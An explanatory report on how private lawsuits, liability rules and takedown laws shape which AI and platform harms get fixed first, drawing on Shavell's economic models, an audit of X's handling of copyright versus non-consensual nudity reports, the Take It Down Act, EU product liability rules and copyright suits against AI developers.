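# Private lawsuits and the order in which AI harms are fixed

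## How a lawsuit can force a fix, and which harms produce a plaintiff

Makers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face lawsuits over many kinds of harm, including copied books, false accusations against real people and the suicides of chatbot users. In a private lawsuit, an injured person or business (the plaintiff) asks a court to make whoever caused the injury pay for it. The suit also gives the company a reason to change its product, since another injury could mean another payment. How strong that reason is depends a great deal on the harm. A record label has lawyers and a list of exactly what it owns, while a million people who each received slightly worse information have neither. A company that responds to lawsuits may therefore first fix the harms whose victims can sue, even if other harms do more damage.

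Lawsuits matter more in AI than in older industries because AI is lightly regulated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legally required. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that until this changes, the most advanced systems fall largely under tort law, which decides when an injured person can recover a loss from whoever caused it.

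### Negligence and product liability

*Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey by the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell, describes two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than a standard the court sets, known as due care. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

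Product liability law makes a maker or seller pay for injuries from a defective product. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes it as strict liability for injuries from foreseeable uses of products with defects in their design, manufacture or accompanying information. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* explains that a manufacturing defect is a production mistake that makes an item depart from its specifications. Copies of a program are normally identical, so suits over software rely mainly on claims of bad design and missing warnings. Ramakrishnan reports that no US state court has clearly settled whether software is a product at all, and that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers.

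Either rule can make a precaution worth buying. Suppose a safety feature costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a $1 million injury from 10% to 2%. Without the feature, a strictly liable company expects to pay $100,000. With it, the company spends $50,000 and still expects to pay $20,000, a total of $70,000, so it buys the feature. If the rule is negligence and courts regard the feature as due care, the company compares $50,000 and no liability with $100,000, and again buys. In Shavell's notation, the company chooses the spending on care, x, that minimises

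x + p(x)h

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and h is the harm. Society wants to minimise the same sum.

A weakness of negligence is that a court can demand only the care it can observe. Shavell's example of care it cannot observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An AI company can easily show a judge a filter that blocks a list of names, but its effort to make a model truthful in general is much harder to measure. Negligence therefore probably gives the company more reason to build the filter than to make the model truthful.

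### From a suit to a changed product

Damages, the money a court awards, lead a company to change its product only if it expects the change to cost less than paying again. In 2025 Anthropic, maker of the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion, but even a payment that large does not in itself require a change to the product.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It works more directly, because a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. US copyright law also lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies. Injunctions often come late, but a judge can grant a preliminary one before trial if the plaintiff is likely to win and faces harm that money could not repair.

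Most suits end in a settlement. The two sides can agree on a product change that no court would have ordered, or only on a payment and confidentiality.

Before a US trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Emails in which staff discuss a known danger raise the likely award and may attract regulators and more plaintiffs. However, Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies on those developers to discover the risks.

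A lawsuit can attract publicity long before a judge rules, because a complaint is normally a public document that customers, investors and legislators can read about. Sometimes a lawyer's letter is enough to force a fix. A DMCA takedown notice, sent under a 1998 US copyright law, is a standardised threat of this kind, because a platform that ignores one risks losing its protection from copyright suits.

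### Losses with and without a plaintiff

Courts award money for bodily injury and damaged property. Copyright owners can sue over copying, and people can sue for defamation over false statements that damage their reputation. In all these cases, someone in particular has suffered the loss and can usually describe it. Owners of creative work have a further advantage because Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from most suits over what their users post, does not block intellectual property claims.

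Claims for financial loss or emotional distress are weaker, because US negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing them only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives two cases that fall outside those circumstances. In one, a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. In the other, a carelessly released model talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress. Under existing negligence doctrine, neither victim could recover from the developer or anyone else. He proposes that courts widen the duty of care so that developers must guard against model conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Contract and consumer-protection law already help some paying customers, but a $20 loss rarely justifies the trouble of a claim.

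A decline in the quality of public information is even harder to sue over. If a chatbot gives millions of voters a slightly misleading account of a tax proposal, no single voter can show a loss, and most will never notice. This is a diffuse harm, meaning one spread over so many people, or so hard to trace, that no one person has reason to sue.

A danger that has not yet hurt anyone seldom supports a claim for damages either. In US federal courts a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court allowed damages for the false marks only to the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses. The marks on the other 6,332 had stayed in the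 bureau's files, and the majority regarded them as a risk of harm that had not come about.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine when society should let victims sue after an accident and when it should set safety rules beforehand.

- **Knowledge of the risk.** A company usually understands its own product better than an agency does. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so this tends to favour lawsuits.
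- **Administrative cost.** Courts and lawyers are expensive, but they start work only after a harm. Regulators have to supervise the careful and the careless alike, which again tends to favour lawsuits.
- **Inability to pay.** A company cannot lose more than it has, so very large harms call for regulation.
- **The chance of escaping suit.** If victims do not sue, liability gives the company little reason to take care. This too favours regulation.

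The last two factors have an exact form in a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. There the company minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is what the company owns. If q is below 1, or the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company takes less care than it should. In the example of the $50,000 safety feature, suppose only four victims in ten sue. Going without the feature now costs the company an expected $40,000, while buying it costs $58,000. The company leaves it out, although society would be $30,000 better off with it. Shavell mentions health and environmental risks as areas where suits are unlikely, because the harm is hard to trace or highly dispersed.

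Regulation is also flawed in the model, because the agency cannot see how dangerous each company is. It sets one standard, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability alone gives the best result when suits are certain and companies can pay in full. Regulation alone does as well as any combination when suits are very unlikely or companies have very few assets. Between these extremes, Shavell finds that the two work best together. The best legal minimum is then lower than it would be under regulation alone, because liability pushes the more dangerous companies above it. He also considers a case in which the agency knows something about the danger that companies do not. Companies that underestimate a risk take too little care even if every victim sues.

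*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how injurers behave when they cannot pay for all the harm they cause. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. A power company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose at most $100 million. Negligence gives such companies somewhat more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose a company worth $600,000 is deciding whether to buy the $50,000 feature, and expects to pay $60,000 in damages without it. Under strict liability, buying the feature would bring its total expected cost to $62,000, so it declines. Under negligence, buying the feature frees it from liability, so its total cost is $50,000 and it buys.

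Insurance helps if the insurer can check precautions and set premiums accordingly. If it cannot, the policyholder has less reason to be careful than without insurance. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can easily verify, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may be unable to judge. Large AI developers can pay damages for a death or for copying books, but the damages from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets. Proposals for punitive damages against catastrophic risk respond to this problem.

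Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argues that plaintiffs' reasons for suing differ from society's. Plaintiffs ignore the legal costs their suits impose on others, which can lead to too many suits, and the benefit to strangers when a suit makes companies more careful, which can lead to too few. For example, a user who lost $500 and would have to spend $2,000 on a lawyer would not sue, even if her suit would prompt a $10,000 repair that spared thousands of others the same loss. But a publisher with a $1 million claim over an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented would sue, and the two sides would each spend $300,000 on lawyers without making anyone safer. Plaintiffs' interests also differ from society's in the choice between settlement and trial.

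### What the company expects to pay

A developer's expected liability is the chance of a suit, times the chance of losing it, times the amount the developer would then owe. Suppose a chatbot has two faults, and its developer loses every suit over them. A document-handling fault costs one well-funded business $2 million, and that business sues with probability 0.9. A billing fault costs a million users $20 each, and each user sues with probability 0.01.

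Business: 0.9 × $2,000,000 = **$1,800,000**

Users: 1,000,000 × 0.01 × $20 = **$200,000**

The users have lost $20 million in total, ten times as much as the business, but the developer expects to pay them only one ninth as much. It expects to pay 90 cents for each dollar the business lost and one cent for each dollar the users lost. If each repair costs $500,000, a developer that considers only liability will repair the document fault but not the billing fault. Competition for the same engineers could delay the billing repair further, and economists study this possibility with models of divided effort. Companies also have other reasons to fix things, such as keeping their customers.

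The figure for the users leaves out the cost of answering claims. If one user in a hundred brought a separate claim, the developer would face 10,000 claims and, at $200 each, spend $2 million answering them before compensating anyone. That would be reason enough to fix the billing fault. But hardly anyone sues alone over $20. Shavell, in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, uses the term "negative value suits" for claims that cost more to pursue than the plaintiff is likely to win.

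Legal rules can change these numbers greatly. Statutory damages are sums that a law sets for each violation, and a plaintiff can collect them without proving the actual loss. US copyright law sets them at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, and mostly limits them to works that the owner registered in time. An owner of 10,000 registered songs can therefore have a large claim without showing a single lost sale. Legislators can do the same for other victims. One of the recent bills that Ramakrishnan lists, in Florida, would let minors and their guardians sue operators of companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, for up to $10,000 per violation.

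Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of the winnings, often about a third, and gets nothing if the case fails. This lets a poor client sue if the likely award is large. No lawyer would take a case over a $20 loss, but a class action lets one plaintiff sue for everybody with the same complaint, and a share of $20 million is worth years of work. Before a class action can go ahead, a judge must agree that the claims have enough in common, and harms that vary from user to user often fail this test.

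Arbitration clauses can keep customers from suing in court. Many companies' terms of service send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid class actions. The US Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax charged on a phone advertised as free. These clauses bind people who accepted the terms. A novelist whose book was used as training data may never have accepted them, and can still go to court. Customers therefore often find it harder to take a case to court than people who have no agreement with the company. Some law firms have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, which again makes the claims expensive for the company to answer.

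The table applies these rules to the billing fault, with invented probabilities. The users' loss is $20 million in every row.

| Rule | Suits and sums | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual suits only | 1% of users sue for $20 each | $200,000 |
| Statutory damages of $1,000 | 1% of users sue for $1,000 each | $10 million |
| Class action | 30% chance of one suit for $20 million | $6 million |
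| Class action with statutory damages | 30% chance of one suit for $1 billion | $300 million |
| Class action, but only a tenth of users have standing | 30% chance of one suit for $2 million | $600,000 |
| Arbitration clause that bars class actions | 0.01% of users claim $20 each | $2,000 |

### The new European rules

US courts have left open whether software is a product, but the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes it one, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive also treats AI developers as manufacturers, and victims do not have to prove fault. The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. An AI system that changes substantially through an update or continued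 learning counts as a new product from that moment, so some older systems will also come under the new rules.

Under the directive, only individuals have a right to compensation, and only for three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. Financial loss alone, privacy violations and discrimination give no claim under the directive, though other laws may cover them. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It does not count information as a product, so it may be hard to use against a chatbot whose only fault is a wrong answer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling AI agents is therefore liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and gives the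 example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves its agent's losses with the client.

Within those limits, the directive makes suing easier. It removes the old rule that excluded the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim only has to show that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. Terms of service cannot exclude liability, and national law cannot cap it. A company can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may withdraw that defence for some products.

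A directive generally binds private companies only after each country has written it into national law. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December 2026, Januschewsky reported. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew it in 2025 and that members of the European Parliament now disagree about reviving it. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and one Green member wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. The centre-right considers the EU's existing AI Act sufficient. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate, including over harm that occurs before a system goes on sale.

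### Dating a fix

Five dates allow harms to be compared: the first public report, the first legal threat, the lawsuit, the day the fix came into use, and the first check by someone outside the company. Fix time is the number of days from a stated starting point to the day the fix came into use, so it depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose a newspaper reports a fault on 1 March, a lawyer sends a letter threatening to sue on 20 March, the victim sues on 1 June, and the company changes the product on 11 June. The fix took 102 days from the report, 83 from the letter, and 10 from the lawsuit.

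Fixes also differ in depth. A payment alone leaves the product unchanged. A narrow filter blocks particular words, names or works without altering the model's general behaviour. A product setting, such as an age limit, changes what people can do with the system. Retraining alters the model itself, and withdrawal removes the product or feature. This order from shallow to deep is rough, since a well-designed setting can protect more people than a poor round of retraining. Outside checks on whether a fix worked are often missing. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how common and severe AI-made scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images are remain limited, so it can be hard to tell whether a fix reduced the harm.

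Even a complete set of dates cannot prove that a suit caused a fix. The news story that led a victim to a lawyer may also have led the company to act, and a regulator may have called in the same week. A change that appears ten days after a suit could have been in development for months. Legal threats are often private, so the most important date may be unknown. Some faults are also easier to repair than others. Engineers can block a name in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes far longer. And if a company repairs a fault because it expects a suit, the suit may never be filed, so liability can have its greatest effect in cases that leave no court record.

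Companies have little reason to announce that a claim prompted a repair. US evidence rules stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, and under the European Union's directive, an update alone does not show that the earlier version was defective. Both rules make it safer to fix a product during a dispute, but neither requires a company to explain why it did. A cleaner test of whether claims prompt repairs would compare complaints about the same harm on the same platform that differ only in their legal ground.

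## The same kind of image, reported as copyright or as abuse: an experiment on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of reporting the same harm on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, posted 50 AI-generated nude images, reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 as non-consensual nudity, and tracked them for 21 days. X removed all 25 images reported as copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of those reported as non-consensual nudity during the 21 days.

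Non-consensual intimate images are sexual pictures of a person, real or AI-made, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which one in eight US adults had experienced such sharing or a threat of it. Most victims are women. Image generators have made the problem worse, because an abuser now needs only a photograph of someone's face.

### How the audit worked

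Li and colleagues used an image model to make five pictures, each of a different fictional woman. All five looked white and between 25 and 35 years old, and were nude from the waist up with their faces showing. Making them similar reduced the risk that X would treat some complaints differently because of race or age. The researchers then opened ten X accounts within three days, and each account posted all five pictures. The posts had no captions, only three hashtags common on pornography.

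The ten posting accounts were nearly identical. None had a biography or a profile photo, and each followed 10 to 15 popular accounts about sports, cooking, photography or pets. Five other accounts, one for each fictional woman, filed a separate report for every post. They reported copyright infringement for five of the posting accounts and non-consensual nudity for the other five. They filed the nudity reports 10 to 12 days after the images were posted and the copyright reports a week later. The delay gave X time to find the images by itself, but it evidently didn't find them.

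In both reports, the sender told X that they did not consent to the post and wanted it removed immediately. The nudity report was three short sentences long. The copyright report also included a statement, made under penalty of perjury, that the sender could act for the copyright owner. In a trial run, X had responded to a shorter copyright report by asking for more information. In another trial run, X removed one copy of a picture but left duplicates in place, even on the same account.

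An audit of this kind cannot get informed consent from the people it tests. The university's ethics board classed the study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers cannot rely on such boards alone. They invented the women in the images to avoid exposing real victims, and ran each face through facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that it matched nobody. They did nothing to spread the posts. They chose X partly because on Reddit, volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures. The 25 copyright notices added about 0.017% to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year.

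### Results

The fastest removal took about 13 hours, and the average was 20.3 hours. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and emailed each a copy of the complaint. The five accounts in the nudity group received no penalty and no message, although X's written policy called for immediately and permanently suspending anyone who originally posts such material.

The posts averaged only 8.22 views over three weeks, with a median of 7, and drew no likes, reposts or comments. The copyright group averaged 7.36 views and the nudity group 9.08, so X was not prioritizing the images that more people had seen. Li and colleagues cite research that online content reaches its peak within 30 hours. For an image that spreads, removal after 20 hours can therefore still prevent much of the harm, while removal after three weeks prevents very little.

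Before starting, the researchers calculated how many posts they needed. They assumed a much weaker effect than their trial runs had suggested, and wanted an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The answer was 34. They used 50 but did not report a significance test on the removal rates. Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split this extreme, is easy to apply here. Suppose that 25 of the 50 images were going to come down whatever the complaint said. The number of ways to choose those 25 is

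C(50, 25) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁴

and only two of them put every removal in the same group. The probability is about 1 in 63 trillion.

That figure overstates the evidence, because the 50 reports were not independent. X worked through the copyright reports in batches and removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other. A more cautious calculation counts the ten accounts instead of the 50 images. There are 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten, so the probability of a perfect split by chance is 2/252, or about 0.8%. Such a split is still unlikely to happen by chance, but much less so than the first figure suggests.

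### The DMCA and Section 230

The two complaints differed in what X risked by ignoring them, though neither was a lawsuit. Section 230 protects platforms almost unconditionally, so a platform that learns of an abusive picture and leaves it up usually keeps its protection. At the time of the audit, 48 states and Washington, D.C. had laws against non-consensual intimate images. Those laws mainly punish the person who shared the picture, who may be anonymous or abroad, and do little to get it off a platform.

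The DMCA, by contrast, protects a platform from copyright suits only if the platform promptly removes infringing posts after a valid notice and cuts off repeat infringers, among other conditions. The suspensions in the audit are consistent with the repeat-infringer condition.

Ignoring a copyright notice therefore added more to X's expected liability than ignoring a nudity report, which added almost nothing. The sum at stake over a single private photograph was probably still small, because few people register the copyright in their selfies, so most victims could not collect statutory damages. X more likely acted fast because it had already built a system to satisfy film studios, record labels and other owners of many valuable works. The fictional women's notices went through the same system.

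Their claims were also legally doubtful. US copyright protects only human authorship, so pictures that a model generated from a prompt probably had no copyright owner. X removed the pictures anyway, which suggests that it checked the form of the notices more than their merits.

The threat behind a copyright notice has weakened since the audit. In *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), the Supreme Court ruled for an internet provider that had kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright, and in effect ended Sony's attempt to revive a $1 billion award. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* explains that a company is no longer liable merely because it serves the public knowing that some people will infringe. The copyright owner must show that the company encouraged infringement or designed its service for it.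 The ruling also applies to social media, according to *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the ruling consigns the DMCA's protection "to obsolescence", since platforms hardly need a defence against claims that would fail anyway.

The Cox ruling did not make platforms immune from copyright liability. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) expect copyright owners to try new legal strategies and probably turn to Congress. The law firm Perkins Coie predicts in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* that most companies will keep following the DMCA for extra protection. But it is uncertain whether X would still remove the same 25 images within a day.

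### Why many victims cannot use copyright

The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright in it, so a woman who took a nude selfie can send a DMCA notice when her former partner posts it. If he took the picture, the copyright is his. A deepfake victim did not make the fake either, although she may own the selfie someone used to make it.

Even a victim who owns the copyright in the picture may hesitate to send X a DMCA notice, because it must include her full name and street address, and X forwards it to whoever posted the image. A woman whose stalker has published her pictures may have to reveal her address to him. Some companies file notices for a fee, but many victims cannot afford it.

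Legal scholars disagree about whether victims should use copyright this way. Supporters point out that it works where other reporting channels fail. Critics, as Li and colleagues summarise them, fear that it would "distort the intellectual property system". Copyright exists to encourage people to create and publish works, mostly by protecting their income, whereas a victim wants a picture to disappear. If a court stretched copyright to help her, a politician could use the same precedent to suppress an embarrassing photograph. Li and colleagues conclude that victims need a dedicated law.

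### Other explanations for the result

The two groups of reports differed in more than their legal ground. The copyright reports were longer and came a week later. X's nudity form also called for official identification. The women in the images were fictional and had none, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. If X discarded reports without valid identification, real victims might have had more success with the form.

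Nudity reports are also harder to judge. X allows consensual pornography, and a moderator usually cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication, whereas a copyright notice comes with a link to the original. This difficulty could explain some wrong decisions or requests for more evidence, but it does not easily explain why 25 reports went three weeks without any reply. The nudity form may have been broken or unstaffed. That would still fit the liability explanation, since X had little legal reason to maintain the form, but we could then learn less from the result about how X weighs individual complaints.

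The experiences of real victims give some reason to think that the failure was not limited to the audit's invented victims. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) studied how victims report this kind of abuse in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* and concluded that platforms' structures and practices add to the harm. However, the audit covered only X, which has tolerated a wider range of content since Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Facebook's owner, Meta, had the same protection under Section 230 and still adopted technology to find and block copies of known intimate images, so a company can evidently act on this harm without a strong threat of private suits.

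Li and colleagues list further limits. They made only 50 posts, on new accounts with few followers, so they could not see what happens when a picture spreads quickly. All five women were young and white, and the legal comparison applies only to the United States. The audit also tested whether X would remove posts, which it can do in seconds. Stopping an image generator such as X's own Grok from making sexualised pictures of real people is much more complicated, because it requires changing the generator or what users can do with it.

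### The Take It Down Act

At the time of the audit, no federal law required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images of adults. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made publishing them a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove a reported image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim does not need to own the copyright, and the law covers deepfakes. Her request must identify the image, give contact details and state her good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication. The duty to remove copies could fill the gap that the Michigan team found in its trial runs. The 48-hour deadline is more than twice the average of 20.3 hours that X took to act on the copyright reports.

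The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. Civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026). If each of the 25 ignored nudity reports in the audit had been a violation, X would have faced up to $1,327,200. A victim cannot sue a platform under the Act for ignoring her request, but she can complain to the FTC. X's expected penalty therefore depends on how often the agency acts. At a 1% chance of the full penalty, the expected penalty for ignoring a request would be about $531, probably still more than the cost of reviewing it.

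| | Section 230 | DMCA | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand removal | Nobody | Copyright owner or agent | Person shown, or their representative |
| Deadline | None | Prompt removal | 48 hours |
| If the platform ignores a valid request | It usually keeps its protection | It can lose its protection from copyright suits | The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation |
| What the requester must state | Not applicable | Authority to act for the owner, under penalty of perjury | Good-faith belief that there was no consent |

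Most large platforms had reporting tools ready by the deadline. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report deepfake nudes on all but Apple's App Store. X had added an option that names the Act. Indicator did not test whether the platforms removed anything. X already had a form for non-consensual nudity in 2024, so the new option alone is weak evidence that victims will now get a different result.

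### Enforcement since May 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reminded 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations (FTC, 2026). Before the end of May the agency also sent warning letters to a dozen "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It did not name the sites. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that the agency told them to comply immediately or risk legal action and fines.

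The FTC appears not to have sued any platform under the Act by early December 2026. On 23 September it was still explaining to victims how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No one seems to have repeated the Michigan audit under the new law, although the same method could measure whether X now meets the 48-hour deadline.

Criminal enforcement has moved faster. A court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for crimes that included making threats and using real and AI-generated sexual images. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) describes this as the first sentencing under the Act. In June, TechSpot reported that the Justice Department had seized websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women (*Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).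 The department seized two more sites in October, in an operation against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images (Justice Department, *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites*, 2026). These cases punish abusers and close sites that specialise in abuse, but they put little direct pressure on a large platform that is slow to answer complaints.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that she expects enforcement to depend on politics. She thinks X and other platforms close to the Trump administration may face few consequences even if they break the law, while less favoured companies rush to comply. Copyright owners, by contrast, can sue a platform themselves, whatever the government thinks of it.

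### The risk of wrongful removal

Pfefferkorn also warns that the Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". A platform that leaves up an image after a valid request risks a fine, while one that takes down a lawful image in good faith is immune. If a moderator thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being valid, and the FTC would fine every violation in full, leaving the image up costs the platform an expected $2,654. The platform therefore has a financial reason to remove an image that is probably lawful.

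Pfefferkorn is especially concerned about false reports against trans people, sex workers who consented to their own images, and political speech. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself. The DMCA has somewhat better safeguards, since users can contest the removal of their posts and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim can owe damages. Even so, X removed 25 images in the audit in response to copyright claims that were probably invalid.

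Qiwei Li, the audit's lead author, shares part of this concern. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Li calls legal pressure the part of the Act that could work, but warns that fast mandatory removals could also take down other material. Li adds that victims must still search for their own pictures, report them and start again whenever the pictures reappear on another site.

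It is hard for outsiders to measure how often platforms remove the wrong things. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports advocates' complaints that platforms aren't transparent about how they decide what to take down. Techdirt (2026) published a call for platforms to include removals under the Act in their regular transparency reports. Data on requests, refusals and response times would help show whether platforms meet the deadline, but someone would also have to review a sample of the decisions to detect wrongful removals.

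## Song lyrics, news articles and books: what copyright suits changed

X probably built its fast copyright takedown system for film studios, record labels and publishers. Since 2023, publishers and authors have also sued AI developers over the copying of their works as training data and over chatbots that repeat those works to users. A developer can often stop a chatbot from repeating a text without changing how it trains the model, so a suit can end the repetition but not the use of the works as training data.

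| Case | Filed | Change to the product | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concord v. Anthropic | 18 October 2023 | Narrow filter on song lyrics, binding since 2 January 2025 | No award so far |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | 27 December 2023 | Promised work on repeated articles, without a deadline | No award by January 2026 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | 19 August 2024 | None | $1.5 billion settlement |

### The music publishers and the lyrics guardrails

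Universal, Concord, ABKCO and several related music publishers sued Anthropic in a federal court in Tennessee. They said they controlled the rights to millions of songs and listed 500 of them. On 16 November 2023 they asked for a preliminary injunction. The Tennessee court decided in June 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and sent the case to California without ruling on the request. The publishers filed the request again on 1 August, and Judge Eumi Lee heard it on 25 November.

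At the hearing, Lee strongly recommended that the two sides agree on the part of the request that concerned Claude's outputs, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024). They did so on 30 December, and Lee approved their *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) on 2 January 2025, 442 days after the complaint.

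Under the agreement, Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails against copyrighted outputs and apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective. If lyrics still get through, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing at any time during the case. Anthropic must then investigate and eventually explain in writing when and how it will address the problem, or state clearly that it won't. The agreement sets no deadline in days or acceptable failure rate and requires no outside testing, but the publishers can ask the judge to intervene quickly, an option few other people who find a fault in Claude have if Anthropic ignores them.

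The publishers waited 442 days for a binding promise, but less time for the filter itself. In August 2024 they asked the court to make Anthropic "maintain its already-implemented guardrails", so some protection was in use within 288 days of the complaint. In an April 2026 motion, summarised in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic said that it had long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and had later strengthened them. If the strengthening came soon after the complaint, the suit may have prompted it. The agreement mainly made an existing filter harder to remove.

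Anthropic and the publishers still disagree about the outputs that did get through. Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude is the infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples. The publishers reply that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the songs, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

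### How a filter for copyrighted text works

The agreement describes Anthropic's guardrails only as measures that act on text input and output. In a common kind of output filter, software takes a collection of protected texts, removes the punctuation, and changes capital letters to lowercase. It then splits each text into overlapping runs of, for example, eight words and converts each run into a short number called a hash. Each time the model adds a word to its answer, the software hashes the latest eight words and checks for a match among the stored hashes. After one match, or several in a row, it can stop the answer or make the model choose a different word. An input filter can also catch a request for a song's full lyrics before the model starts writing.

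The list is small by the standards of a large AI developer. A song of 300 words contains

300 − 8 + 1 = 293

overlapping runs, so a million such songs produce 293 million hashes. At eight bytes each, they take up about 2.3 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

Choosing how many consecutive matching words should trigger the filter is harder. If it blocks runs of four words, it will interrupt people who use common phrases, but if it requires an exact match of eight, text with every eighth word changed will get through. Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every exact match, but models still reproduced the same text with small changes. Looser matching catches more of these near-copies but also blocks more legitimate quotation, for example in an album review.

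A filter that stops a model from reproducing copyrighted text is much easier to build than most safety fixes. The copyright owner can supply the list of texts, and a computer can decide whether two passages match. The model stays the same, so engineers do not have to check whether the fix has damaged its other abilities. Nobody can write a similar list of every answer that might harm a suicidal user, because the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. A family suing OpenAI over their son's suicide later drew this contrast in their complaint. Film characters are also harder to filter than lyrics because a picture has no fixed wording, a problem OpenAI faced with its video app Sora.

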